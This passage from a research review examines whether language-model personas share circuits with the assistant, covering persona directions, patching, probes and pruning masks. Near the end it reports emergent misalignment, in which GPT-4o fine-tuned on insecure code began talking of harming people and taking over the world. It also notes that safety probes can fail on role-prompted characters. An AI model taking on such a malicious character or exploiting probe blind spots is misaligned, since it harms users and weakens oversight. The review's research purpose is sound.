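A model that reasons with common features, but marks the answer as French at an earlier layer, would give much the same logit-lens reading as a model that reasons in French. So the shift in wording is weak evidence of separate circuits. The inconsistent answers are harder to explain without separate circuits. In the smaller models, leaning more towards the question's own language often went with lower accuracy and less transfer of correct answers from other languages. Steering the activations towards English improved these models' scores. Leaning towards the question's language did less harm in the larger models, and Lim and colleagues suggest that these have enough parameters to store and retrieve knowledge in each language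 independently, as the capacity argument predicts.

### Evidence that newer models share more

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on six languages. They counted a neuron as important for a language if removing it noticeably changed the model's output on text in that language. They called neurons important for all six languages "shared" and those important for only some of them "exclusive". The label "exclusive" is too strong, because a neuron important for five languages counts as exclusive to each of the five.

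They then switched off each group and measured, per neuron removed, how much worse the model became at predicting text. In the early models, shared and exclusive neurons mattered about equally. In recent ones, removing the shared neurons often did several orders of magnitude more damage. The ratio of shared to exclusive neurons also rose from one generation to the next among models of similar size, and with scores on multilingual tests.

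Scarcity could still explain that trend, because a newer model of the same size usually knows more and so may have less spare capacity than its predecessor. The comparison across sizes is more useful here, and it suggests that scarcity is not the explanation. Chen and colleagues rate the importance of shared neurons as low in Llama 3.2 1B, medium in Llama 3.2 3B and high in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Study | Sizes compared | What it measures | Sharing in larger models |
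|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Circuits Thread | Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model | Features active on translations of the same paragraph | Higher |
| Chen and colleagues | 1 to 8 billion parameters | Damage from removing shared neurons, relative to exclusive ones | Higher |
| Tang and colleagues | 7 to 70 billion | How selective the most selective 1% of neurons are | Lower |
| Lim and colleagues | 2 to 32 billion | Whether middle layers favour English answers | Lower |

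The two studies that found more sharing measured it more directly, but Chen and colleagues tested no model above 9 billion parameters, and Anthropic did not give the sizes of its two models. There is therefore moderately strong evidence that limited capacity is not the only reason languages share circuits. The evidence is much weaker on whether very large models share them to the same degree.

Larger models may also share more across languages because they usually train on more text, which gives them more chance to learn what the languages have in common. Multilingual models shift towards sharing during pre-training. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) reports this shift in three sizes of BLOOM, a multilingual model, but with severe drops along the way, especially in the smaller models. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes the same shift in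 BLOOM's features.

Sharing across languages doesn't depend on English either. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), a GPT-2 model trained on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese still developed a common representation space.

### Sharing depends on the computation

The GPT-2 study found that circuits for determiners, such as "the" and "a", were largely specific to each language. But Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, found common features for concepts such as grammatical number in languages with very different structures. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) offers an explanation. It traced how models from five families match a verb to its subject in 29 languages, and found partly shared circuits. Languages shared most when they required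 the same grammatical operation, and belonging to the same broad class of languages mattered less.

If characters behave like languages, a pirate character and the assistant should share circuits for operations they have in common, such as planning a route. Rules for diction would differ between characters, much as rules for determiners differ between languages. Separate circuits would then be more likely for traits than for capabilities.

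Lim and colleagues found that models could not use knowledge learned in other languages when working in Yoruba, which has little training text, even as the models grew. Similarly, a rare character might plan badly because training never properly connected it to the planning circuits that the other characters use.

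## What a role prompt changes inside the model

When a role prompt worsens a model's answer, the model may have skipped the computation that usually produces the good answer, or done it and then written something else. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of informal notes the company describes as preliminary, includes a small example. The researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku "You are a preschool student. Answer directly." and asked for the square root of 27. The model replied that it didn't know and asked to play with blocks instead. With no system prompt, or when told it was a graduate student, it correctly answered 3√3.

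### A preschooler and the square root of 27

An attribution graph splits the activations for one prompt into features and estimates how strongly each feature affects later ones and the output. In one such graph, the words "preschool student" activate features for preschool-age children, although the prompt never mentions an age or uses the word "child". These activate features for role-playing as a child, some of which respond to children's speech and others to the assistant playing a part on request. The child features then make the answer "I don't know" more likely.

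Steering confirmed that the child features affect behaviour. When asked its age without a role prompt, Haiku normally says that it is Claude, an AI. When the researchers amplified a single child feature threefold, Haiku said "I'm 5 years old!"

The refusal also depends on a feature that the model uses outside the role, which responds to problems that "cannot easily be solved". The square root of 27 activates this feature for both the graduate student and the preschooler. The feature can't cause a refusal by itself, because the graduate student answers. The square root of 25 doesn't activate it, and the preschooler answers that question. When the researchers amplified the feature on the easier question, the preschooler became more likely to refuse. The prompt therefore adds the child features to an estimate of difficulty that the network makes anyway, and the two together lead to "I don't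 know".

The selection hypothesis predicts this result, but the evidence is a single graph for a single prompt. Anthropic's account also doesn't trace the arithmetic. When playing a preschooler, the network might still calculate 3√3 and leave it out of the answer, or the role might stop the calculation early. To find out, researchers would have to look in the preschooler run for the features that produce 3√3.

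### How one word reaches the answer

*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) traces how assigned roles affect processing inside a language model. The main model was Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, and it was tested on thousands of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,024 questions in 57 subjects. The system prompt gave the model one of 16 identities, such as "good student", "bad student" or "Asian student". Any two prompts for the same question differed by one token.

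The roles had very little effect on the answers. On average, students with negative descriptions gave the correct option a probability about 0.27 percentage points lower than students with positive ones did. The gap is statistically significant because there were so many questions, but it would hardly matter to a user. The racial and colour identities produced no consistent pattern.

To trace the effect, Poonia and Jain chose ten pairs of identities and kept the questions that the first identity got right and the second got wrong. They patched one component's activations from the first identity's run into the second's, and measured

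effect = (change in the correct option's logit) − (change in the average logit of all four options)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the correct option's logit rises from 10 to 10.5 and the average logit of the four options rises from 9.05 to 9.15. The effect is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Subtracting the change in the average removes any change that raises all four logits equally.

The MLP blocks in layers 1 to 3 and the attention in layers 9 to 11 had the largest effects for all ten pairs. In the first MLP block, copying the activations at the identity word alone worked nearly as well as copying them at every token. The early MLP blocks had no direct effect on the output, so they must act through later layers. Several heads in layers 9 to 13 attended more to words for racial identities than to other identity words. When Poonia and Jain overwrote the early MLP activations with those for a "good"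 or "bad" student, these heads attended to the identity word much less. The early blocks therefore seem to build a richer representation of the identity, which the middle heads use to influence the choice of answer.

The result for the first block is less informative than it looks, because the two prompts differ in only one word and overwriting the block's output at that word is almost the same as replacing the word. The middle heads are more informative because they show where the role begins to affect the rest of the computation. But the roles change the probabilities so little that the kept questions are probably ones on which the model was nearly undecided.

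If the bad student had its own circuit for answering questions, many components after the middle layers would also behave differently in the two runs, and copying their activations should have had large effects. Instead, the large effects were mostly in two narrow groups of layers, which is weak evidence against a separate circuit. Llama 3.2 3B gave similar results. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the MLP block in layer 18 and the attention in layer 1 also had large effects, and Poonia and Jain do not explain why.

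### Where in the layers personas differ most

In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) found large differences between personas only in the last third of the layers. This seems to conflict with the early and middle effects in Llama 3.2 1B, but the models in this study only read statements and never had to play anyone. Each statement was one that a certain kind of person would agree with or reject, and the 14 kinds of person included extraverts, utilitarians and political conservatives. The study used three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 32 layers.

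For each persona, Cintas and colleagues compared the activations for the two kinds of statement. In Llama 3 8B, the distance between the centres of the two groups was about 0.4 at layer 1 for each of five personality traits, and about 27 at layer 31. Some of this increase probably occurs because the residual stream tends to grow as each layer adds to it. The silhouette score avoids that problem by comparing the distance between groups with the spread within them. A score of 0 means the groups overlap, and 1 means they are fully separate. The score rose only from 0.50–0.64 at layer 1 to 0.79–0.81 at layer 31, so much of the separation was already present near the start.

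Cintas and colleagues also searched the last layer of Llama 3 for the activations that best identified each persona. Of the layer's 4,096 activations, 17.6% were important for all five ethical theories, 9.4% for all four political outlooks and 7.6% for all five personality traits. For each political outlook, between 2.1% and 5.5% of the activations were important for that outlook alone, compared with 0.4% to 1.4% for each ethical theory. These are correlations, as the researchers acknowledge, and they come from the layer just before the network chooses a word. Two personas that reasoned alike could still have quite different activations there because they are about to say different things.

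In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-4B answer emotional messages as the default assistant and as four characters: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy. They also had the model write stories with characters in them. They used sparse autoencoders at layers 9, 17 and 22 of the model's 34, and looked at tokens likely to carry information about the speaker, such as "I" and those between the user's message and the reply. After filtering the features, they steered each remaining one up and down, had another language model describe the effect, and checked the descriptions by hand.

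| Features after filtering | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 108 | 225 | 196 |
| Affecting tone, such as formal or childlike | 5 | 48 | 36 |
| Affecting subject matter, such as animals or teaching | 2 | 24 | 42 |
| Present for both the assistant and the roles | 30 | 44 | 24 |
| Present for both the assistant and the stories | 1 | 7 | 4 |

A feature counts as present in a setting if its average activation there is at least half its highest average in any setting. The features that make Poppy sound like a dog mostly appear from the middle layers onwards. Features that make a speaker behave like the assistant, such as by repeatedly offering help, remain active to some extent when the model plays a role but almost disappear when it writes a story. A role prompt therefore seems to modify the assistant, while a character in a story has much less in common with it. Comparing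 a pirate with the assistant would probably give different results if a system prompt created the pirate than if the model wrote a story about one.

The feature that most clearly distinguishes the roles from the assistant is at layer 9 and makes text more vivid and theatrical. It was active in about 4% of samples from the assistant and nearly all samples from the janitor, the robot and the dog, but only 45% of samples from the teacher, whose manner is closest to the assistant's. When the researchers suppressed it while the model was playing an elven archivist, the character kept her name and job but spoke in the assistant's plain, helpful style.

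These findings are a sound account of how roles get their manner, and the main ones also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B. The overlap counts are a poor guide to how much of the network the roles share because, before counting, Danilov and colleagues deliberately removed features that were about equally common in every setting. At layer 17, their filters reduced 31,357 features to 225. They would have removed a feature that helped every speaker plan a route. None of the messages had a right answer, so the study tested traits but not capabilities.

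In Gilg and colleagues' study of preferences, steering changed which task Gemma-3-27B chose mainly when they applied it in layers 17 to 26 of the model's 62.

| Study | What it measures | Where it is strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Poonia and Jain | Effect of a role on multiple-choice answers | Layers 1–3 and 9–11 of 16 |
| Danilov and colleagues | Features for a role's tone and subject matter | Layers 17 and 22 of 34, of the three examined |
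| Gilg and colleagues | Effect of steering on choices between tasks | Layers 17–26 of 62 |
| Cintas and colleagues | Distance between statements that fit a persona and those that don't | Layers 20–31 of 32 |

These results are consistent if the network represents the role early, uses it in the middle layers and expresses it most strongly near the end. A role starts to affect choices in the middle layers, where much of the reasoning would also be expected to happen, so separation in the last layers is no reason to think that a role does not affect reasoning.

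### When the same trait has a different direction

In these studies, the strongest evidence against full sharing is that the model's representations of some traits change with its role. Researchers usually find a trait's direction while the model speaks as the default assistant, by subtracting one set of average activations from another, as Karvonen did for chess skill. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, repeated the procedure under different role prompts. The direction for a trait such as assertiveness depended substantially on the role, and the differences were consistent across traits and roles. They also corresponded to differences in how the model behaved under steering and how well probes worked, so they weren't just noise in the averages.

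*The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that role-prompted characters differ mainly in their distance from the default assistant, so a monitoring probe tuned on the assistant may fail on a character far from it. But a changed direction doesn't necessarily mean a changed mechanism, because the subtraction used to find the direction picks up everything that tends to accompany the trait.

Suppose an assertive assistant states things flatly and an assertive pirate shouts. Let a be the part of the activations that represents assertiveness itself, p the part for flat statements and q the part for shouting. The measured directions are

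assistant: a + p

pirate: a + q

If a, p and q have equal length and lie at right angles, the cosine between the two measured directions, a + p and a + q, is 0.5, which means they are 60 degrees apart. The network could still use the same a in both cases, with the same heads writing it and the same heads reading it. It is also possible to mistake two separate planners for a shared one, since each could write its conclusion in the same direction because the later layers that turn it into words read from that direction.

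Gilg and colleagues found a direction that stays fixed while its readings change with the character Gemma plays. They used the probe for the assistant's preferences, described earlier, to score harmful requests and harmless versions of the same requests, each with a reply that complied. The harmful versions scored 4.52 lower on average when Gemma played the assistant, but 1.15 higher when it played the evil character. The researchers also trained a second probe on a separate model that only encodes text. It still scored the harmful versions lower under the evil prompt, by 1.01, so the wording of the conversation probably doesn't explain the reversal. The direction seems to represent how much the current character favours something.

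Steering along this direction could make the evil character more evil, but it didn't measurably make the assistant evil. So several characters can share a direction that affects their behaviour differently, presumably because later parts of the network also respond to the role.

The evidence for sharing is weaker in a larger model. In Qwen-3.5-122B, steering along the equivalent direction had no comparable effect, and a probe for the assistant didn't transfer to a sadistic character that researchers had trained into the weights. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may compress its characters' preferences into a common space, while a larger one may keep them more separate. They also note that Qwen may respond differently to steering because it sends each token through only some of its parameters.

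Researchers could test whether the mechanism has also changed by ablating the heads that produce assertiveness in the assistant and checking whether the pirate remains assertive. The ICML result shows that characters don't represent traits identically, but a shared circuit that picks up some of each character's style would produce the same result.

### What the character shouldn't know

The limits of a character's knowledge would be easy to enforce if a role prompt switched the network to separate stores of knowledge. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tested this with historical figures such as Darwin in 1882. The prompts changed behaviour, and Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character in every identity test. The researchers then used truth probes to score claims that are false today but the character would have believed, such as that an invisible ether carries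 light. They compared these with false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

The role prompt changed what the model said but had little effect on which claims it represented as true. It did have some effect, since for all 15 historical characters, the scores for the character's own false beliefs fell less than those for other falsehoods. The main test placed each claim in the user's message, so it might have missed a change that appears only when the model speaks as the character, but placing the claims in the model's own reply didn't significantly change the results.

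Characters in more elaborate role-play also use knowledge they shouldn't have. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, wrote 480 scenes in which a character can't perceive some fact, for example because it doesn't understand the language someone is speaking. Each scene had a twin that differed only in the hidden fact, to correct for lucky guesses. Across 11 open-weight models, characters used what someone said in a language they couldn't understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. For speech they couldn't hear, the figure was 72 points. Most of the models could correctly state what the character perceived but didn't apply that information when playing the character.

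Five of the six proprietary models Zhang tested rarely made this mistake, so a model can learn to hold back what a character shouldn't know. But changing both the layout of the scene and the description of the character raised the rate in two proprietary models from near zero to 13 and 21 points. Haiku's preschooler held back an answer that the assistant would have given, while Zhang's characters often stated facts they should have ignored. In both cases, the network has the knowledge, and the role affects whether it reaches the reply. Neither case is evidence about how a character reasons with what it knows.

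### Planning under two roles

Nobody appears to have published a study that traces a planning or multi-step reasoning circuit in one language model while it plays two different characters. The closest paper is *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), but its "personas" are eight stages of problem solving, such as Planner, Solver and Verifier, which it uses to follow and steer a model's reasoning. Steering improved accuracy in three models and substantially reduced it in another. The paper doesn't test whether a pirate and an assistant would go through those stages with the same circuits.

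The studies of real roles don't show whether characters share the model's reasoning circuits. In the MMLU experiment, the model answered with a single letter, and the researchers studied how the role influenced that letter rather than how the network worked out the answer. The model playing a preschooler refused before showing any working. In Gilg and colleagues' study the model chose between tasks, and in Danilov and colleagues' study it chatted. Researchers have also looked for personas in the weights by masking out those a persona doesn't need, but showing that a mask preserves a persona's manner may not test its planning.

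The missing experiment, which would test whether two characters use the same circuit, would be fairly small. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the capital of the state containing Dallas by way of features for Texas, but the prompts didn't assign the model a character. Researchers could ask for the same capital under a pirate prompt and an assistant prompt, and use two paraphrases of the assistant prompt to measure how much the graphs vary without a change of character. If the Texas features appeared in both characters' graphs, the researchers could replace them with features for California and see whether both answers changed from Austin to Sacramento. If only the assistant's answer changed, the pirate would probably be using another route.

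## Persona subnetworks found without training

Experiments with role prompts compare activations without changing the weights. Researchers can also look for a character in the weights by setting many of them to zero and checking which character remains. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* and concluded that a trained model already contains a specialised subnetwork for each persona, which anyone can extract in minutes without further training. This is the strongest published claim that characters have their own parts of the model.

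The idea extends the 2019 lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains small subnetworks that can match the full network's performance. Ye and colleagues propose that a language model contains several such subnetworks, one for each character.

### How to build a mask

For each character, the researchers take a small set of texts in which that character answers questions (128 sampled sentences in their standard set-up) and run the model on them. Every weight in a layer multiplies one input activation. They record the average size of each input and score each weight:

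score = size of the weight × average size of the input it multiplies

For each output neuron, the method keeps the highest-scoring incoming weights and sets the rest to zero, so at 60% sparsity a neuron keeps 40% of them. The pattern of kept and removed weights is the character's mask, and switching characters means swapping masks. The masks cover the attention heads and MLP blocks, but not the layers that turn tokens into activations and back.

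The example below uses made-up numbers for one neuron with five incoming weights, of which each mask keeps two.

| Size of weight | Average input, pirate | Score, pirate | Average input, assistant | Score, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | **0.50** | 1.0 | **0.50** |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | **0.40** | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 1.2 | **0.36** |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.06 |

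Both masks keep the first weight. The pirate's mask also keeps the second and the assistant's keeps the third, because the second weight's input is a little smaller when the assistant speaks. Both characters use the same weights, so their masks can differ only where different inputs change which scores make the cutoff.

This score comes from Wanda, a method for compressing language models. Ye and colleagues also tried a version based on SparseGPT, another compression method, which accounts for how much each input varies.

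For pairs of opposed characters, such as one that seeks power and one that rejects it, they use a contrastive score:

contrastive score = size of the weight × φ((average input for A − average input for B) ÷ spread of the inputs)

The function φ turns negative numbers into zero, or nearly zero, so a weight scores well for character A only if its input is larger when A speaks than when B does. Each weight goes into only one mask, that of the character for which it scores higher. This rule would produce two separate masks from any network, even one whose characters shared everything, so the separation between contrastive masks is not evidence about how the model is organised. Only the behaviour of the masked models can provide that evidence.

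### How the masked models behaved

Ye and colleagues tested the masks on three kinds of question. The first pairs an answer that fits a trait, such as seeking power, with one that goes against it. In the second, the model picks the line a character from a script would say. The third is a questionnaire based on Myers–Briggs personality types. The researchers compared the masks with a persona prompt, with retrieval (adding relevant examples of the persona to the prompt), and with fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy on the first kind of question for Llama-2-13B.

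| Method | Power-seeking | Wealth-seeking | Identifying hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 41.0% | 44.0% | 58.5% |
| Retrieval | 45.5% | 50.5% | 64.5% |
| Wanda mask | 51.5% | 54.5% | 89.0% |
| SparseGPT mask | 52.0% | 58.5% | 84.5% |
| Contrastive Wanda mask | 54.0% | 66.0% | 95.0% |
| Contrastive SparseGPT mask | 56.5% | 64.5% | 96.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 64.0% | 71.0% | 97.5% |

The masks beat prompting and retrieval on every trait, and fine-tuning beat the masks. Results were similar in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, though the researchers don't report fine-tuning for Qwen.

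The power-seeking result is weaker than the gain of 15.5 points suggests. Ye and colleagues describe the task as binary, so guessing should score about 50%, and the best mask scored only 6.5 points above that. All the scores are multiples of half a point, which is consistent with a test of 200 questions, where the standard error of a score near 50% would be about 3.5 points. The prompted model scored below guessing, which suggests it tended to avoid the power-seeking answer even when told to seek power.

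A persona prompt is also a weak baseline here, because these scores come from a base model, which was trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Ye and colleagues also tested the masks on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-2-13B, where the contrastive Wanda mask scored 70.5% on wealth-seeking, compared with 66.0% on the base model. They don't report how well a prompt worked on the instruction-tuned model.

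In the script test, the SparseGPT mask raised Llama-2-13B's accuracy from 18.4% to 41.8% on *Friends* and from 42.1% to 55.3% on *Sherlock*. The reported prompting scores for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B are identical to two decimal places on all five scripts. Two different models are very unlikely to match this closely, so one set of scores was probably copied by mistake.

The Myers–Briggs test sorts people into 16 types, each written as four letters, using four opposed pairs: introversion or extraversion (I/E), intuition or sensing (N/S), feeling or thinking (F/T), and judging or perceiving (J/P). Psychologists haven't validated the test, as the researchers acknowledge, but it provides a fixed way to score manner. With the SparseGPT method at 60% sparsity, the masked model showed the intended type for 12 of the 16 types. Wanda reached 11 of 16 at 40% sparsity but only 7 of 16 at 60%. The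 failures were mostly near misses, such as a mask for INFJ that produced INFP.

### Putting weights back, one layer at a time

Ye and colleagues wanted to show that the masks identify real computation rather than a correlation. Llama-3-8B answers the questionnaire as an ENFJ without a mask. The researchers applied the INFP mask, then restored all the removed weights in one matrix at a time and repeated the questionnaire after each change.

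| Weights restored | I / E | S / N | T / F | P / J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full INFP mask) | 12 / 2 | 4 / 16 | 3 / 17 | 15 / 4 |
| An attention matrix in layer 0 | 11 / 3 | 5 / 15 | 3 / 17 | 17 / 2 |
| An MLP matrix in layer 3 | 9 / 5 | 8 / 12 | 9 / 11 | 6 / 13 |
| An MLP matrix in layer 25 | 10 / 4 | 5 / 15 | 4 / 16 | 9 / 10 |

Restoring the masked weights in most attention matrices changed little, but restoring those in one MLP matrix in layer 3 was enough to switch the model from perceiving back to judging. The researchers conclude that masking those weights was causally necessary for the INFP personality.

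This is good evidence that the mask acts through particular places in the network. But the restored weights are ones that the INFP mask had removed, so the experiment shows that those weights push the model towards its usual personality, and that INFP emerges partly because they are gone. It doesn't show that the remaining weights form an INFP circuit. Lambert (2026), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, similarly writes that masking brings out the target persona by removing neurons that have little connection to it and push the model towards other personalities.

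A mask made from ordinary text would have been a useful control, because removing 60% of a matrix is a severe change, and restoring the weights might move the model towards ENFJ whichever mask it had been using.

Other evidence seems to conflict with the claim that personas are separated mainly in MLP blocks. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that just three attention heads govern persona and style, and that intervening on them changes a model's manner with less loss of coherence than steering the whole residual stream. The two findings may describe different stages of one process, since Poonia and Jain traced the effect of a role from early MLP blocks to attention heads in the middle layers.

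### How much two masks differ

If each character had its own subnetwork, the masks for an introvert and an extravert should keep noticeably different weights. Ye and colleagues report an "average differential mask ratio" for each pair of traits in Llama-2-13B:

| Pair | All weights | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introversion / extraversion | 1.34% | 1.28% | 1.44% |
| Feeling / thinking | 1.08% | 1.03% | 1.14% |
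| Judging / perceiving | 0.76% | 0.73% | 0.79% |
| Intuition / sensing | 0.75% | 0.75% | 0.76% |

Neither the main text nor the appendix defines the ratio. The most natural reading is the share of all weights that one mask keeps and the other removes. The appendix connects these figures to masks at 60% sparsity, where each mask keeps 40% of the weights.

Two unrelated masks give a baseline for judging whether 1.34% is large. If each keeps a random 40% of the weights, a given weight is in the first mask but not the second with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The reverse is equally likely, so the masks differ on 48% of all weights.

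| Share of weights each mask keeps | Share on which two random masks differ | Jaccard overlap of two random masks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 0.11 |
| 40% | 48% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 48% | 0.43 |
| 80% | 32% | 0.67 |

The masks for opposed personality types thus differ about 1/64 to 1/36 as much as unrelated masks would. The introversion and extraversion masks each keep 40% of the weights and share about 39.3 of those 40 percentage points, so their Jaccard overlap is about 0.97. If the ratio counts only the weights in one mask that are missing from the other, the difference doubles to 2.7% and the overlap is about 0.93.

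That is roughly what the scoring rule should produce, since the size of a weight is the same for every character and the inputs differ only somewhat. Calling the result a separate subnetwork for each persona is misleading, because the introvert and extravert subnetworks are almost the same.

The 1.34% difference between the introvert and extravert masks is still large enough to contain a mechanism, since it covers roughly 170 million of Llama-2-13B's approximately 13 billion weights. But some of that difference must be noise. The masks come from samples of 128 sentences, and two samples of introverted text would also produce slightly different averages and so slightly different masks. If those two masks differed by 1%, little of the 1.34% difference would be due to personality. Ye and colleagues don't report this comparison, and they ran everything with one random seed.

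The activations show a similar pattern. At layer 25, those of the INFJ and INFP versions of the model had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with each other, but each had a similarity of only 0.44 with those of the unmasked model. The method failed to tell these two types apart, so more distant types presumably differ more. Still, for this pair, pruning changed the activations much more than the choice of character did.

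Another measurement in the same paper is hard to reconcile with these ratios. Masks for power-seeking and wealth-seeking had a Jaccard overlap of 0.40 with the Wanda method and 0.24 with SparseGPT. Ye and colleagues interpret this as a moderate common core that reflects the traits' similarity, but they don't state how many weights these masks kept. On the Myers–Briggs test, Wanda worked best when it kept 60% of the weights and SparseGPT when it kept 40%. Random masks that kept those shares would overlap by 0.43 and 0.25, slightly more than the real masks did.

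If the researchers used the same settings here, the similar traits of power and wealth share no more weights than expected by chance, while opposed personality types share nearly all of theirs. Even if the Wanda masks kept 40% of the weights, an overlap of 0.40 means that the two masks differ on about 34% of the weights, roughly 25 times as much as the masks for introversion and extraversion. Either the texts for power and wealth activate the network in very different ways, or the overlap ratio doesn't measure what it appears to. Contrastive pruning lowered the overlaps to 0.18 and 0.16, as expected from a method that pushes masks apart.

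### What the shared weights do

On the natural reading, each personality mask shares about 98% of the weights it keeps with the mask for the opposite personality. Those shared weights have to supply grammar, facts, reasoning and everything else the masked model can still do. Ye and colleagues checked the masked models' general abilities on MMLU and on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending to a short passage.

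| Llama-3-8B | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | 0.378 | 0.675 |
| Wanda mask | 0.369 | 0.668 |
| SparseGPT mask | 0.362 | 0.653 |

They describe the loss as at most 1.6%, although the SparseGPT mask lost 2.2 percentage points on HellaSwag.

The MMLU figures are weak evidence that masking does little damage, because the unmasked model scored only 0.378. Guessing would give 0.25, and Meta, which made the model, published a score of about 0.67 for it. Ye and colleagues don't explain how they ran the test. They may have left out the worked examples that usually precede each question, or scored the answers in an unusual way. Because the full model scored only 0.128 above chance, the test has little room to show damage. The SparseGPT mask lowered the score by 0.016, an eighth of that margin. Lambert also warns that removing up to 60% of each layer's connections could harm fluency,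 factual recall or reasoning in ways that coarse benchmarks miss.

Wanda and SparseGPT are compression methods designed to remove weights without harming general performance, so masks built with them should preserve the model's abilities. If they did, that would suggest that the introvert and the extravert answer MMLU questions with nearly the same weights. But the paper gives one score for each pruning method and none for individual personalities, so we can't tell whether masks for different types lose different abilities.

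The persona tests don't show whether characters share reasoning circuits, because they measure traits and don't require a character to plan a route or solve a problem. In the questionnaire, the model describes itself. In the power-seeking questions, it says what it would choose. In one example, the masked model answered that profit should be any company's main goal, while the prompted model gave a more balanced answer. Choosing a line that Sherlock Holmes would say takes some knowledge of Holmes but no deduction. Ye and colleagues treat identifying hallucinations as a behaviour with an opposite, like the other two, rather than as a skill.

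The masks alone can't show whether each character has its own circuits. Researchers impose the masks, whereas the intact model runs on all its weights when a user tells it to be an introvert. A direct test would look for a double dissociation in the intact model. Researchers would remove only the weights that the introvert mask keeps and the extravert mask doesn't, then do the reverse, and check which character's manner or planning got worse each time.

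### Learned masks and smaller targets

Kim, Tack and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-Pruner*, found that naive pruning often severely harms role-play because it doesn't separate redundant knowledge from the traits a character needs. They therefore learned a mask over the MLP neurons instead of calculating one. Starting from a written description of a character, they selected the general questions on which that character's activations differed most from those of other characters, and had a larger model rewrite the answers in the character's voice. They then trained the mask so that the model reproduced those answers, keeping the model's weights frozen and the persona prompt in place.

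Kim and colleagues' masks cut the drop in role-play quality by up to 93.8% compared with the best rival pruning method, but the masked models still did worse than the full model with the same prompt. Kim and colleagues used instruction-tuned models, so the advantage over prompting that Ye and colleagues found may depend partly on Ye and colleagues' use of a base model. The masks do capture something about the character, since a character's own mask did better than one mask for all characters, and characters with similar descriptions had more similar masks, with a correlation of 0.645.

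Kim and colleagues observe that a model's answers about objective facts tend to stay the same across characters, while its answers to questions that call for a perspective or expertise vary more. They kept the 40% of questions most sensitive to the character, so their masks mainly reflect behaviour that differs between characters. The pruned models did about as well as models pruned by other methods on two tests of common sense and elementary science.

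Far smaller interventions can also change personality. Zheng (2026), in *DPN-LE*, used 1,000 contrasting pairs of texts for each trait to choose neurons in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Intervening on 0.5% of the neurons controlled personality about as well as competing methods and preserved performance on reasoning tasks substantially better. Changing a trait through so few neurons while leaving reasoning mostly intact is evidence that the two depend on largely different parts of the network. It is also consistent with personalities sharing the same reasoning circuits, but the experiment changes one personality at a time and doesn't trace how any of them reasons.

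### Eight personas in Gemma

Murugan makes a similar claim in *Persona Subgraphs* (NeurIPS workshop, 2025), based on features instead of weights. He used sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs to find the features that matter for eight personas in Gemma-2-2B. The personas shared 21.3% of their features on average, with Jaccard overlaps from 0.159 to 0.271, and each had between 620 and 1,369 "signature" features that influenced its behaviour. Amplifying a persona's features changed the model's output accordingly.

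An overlap of 0.213 between two sets of equal size means that about 35% of each set is also in the other. It is hard to judge whether this is low, because the published abstract does not give the overlap for two sets of prompts from the same persona. That baseline matters for this model because Li and Subramani found that few of its features recur from prompt to prompt, even within one task.

To exclude features that depend on the wording, Danilov and colleagues removed those that disappeared when they rephrased the prompts, according to *The Assistant in Disguise*, a summary of their study. They still found differences between speakers, and those differences grew with depth. In Gemma-3-4B, the assistant and all four roles shared 24 of the features that survived the filters at layer 9, 20 at layer 17 and 9 at layer 22. In Llama 3.1 8B, the number fell from 45 to 17 to 10.

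Murugan's signature features are also concentrated in layers 21 to 24 of a 26-layer model, near the output. He suggests that personas are high-level behavioural programs built on top of lower-level language processing. A single average over the whole network could therefore hide a lot of sharing in the middle layers. To test this, researchers would have to give all eight personas the same problems and compare the overlap at each layer with a baseline from a single persona.

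## Fine-tuning that changes the model's character

Role prompts and masks work with the weights a model already has. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it could build parts that only a new character uses. It could also leave most of the network unchanged and make the model more likely to speak as a character it learned in pre-training.

In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also unexpectedly began to talk about harming people or taking over the world when users asked about other things. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The coding tasks don't require a malicious character, so the model either already had one or developed it during fine-tuning.

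### A broad change from narrow data

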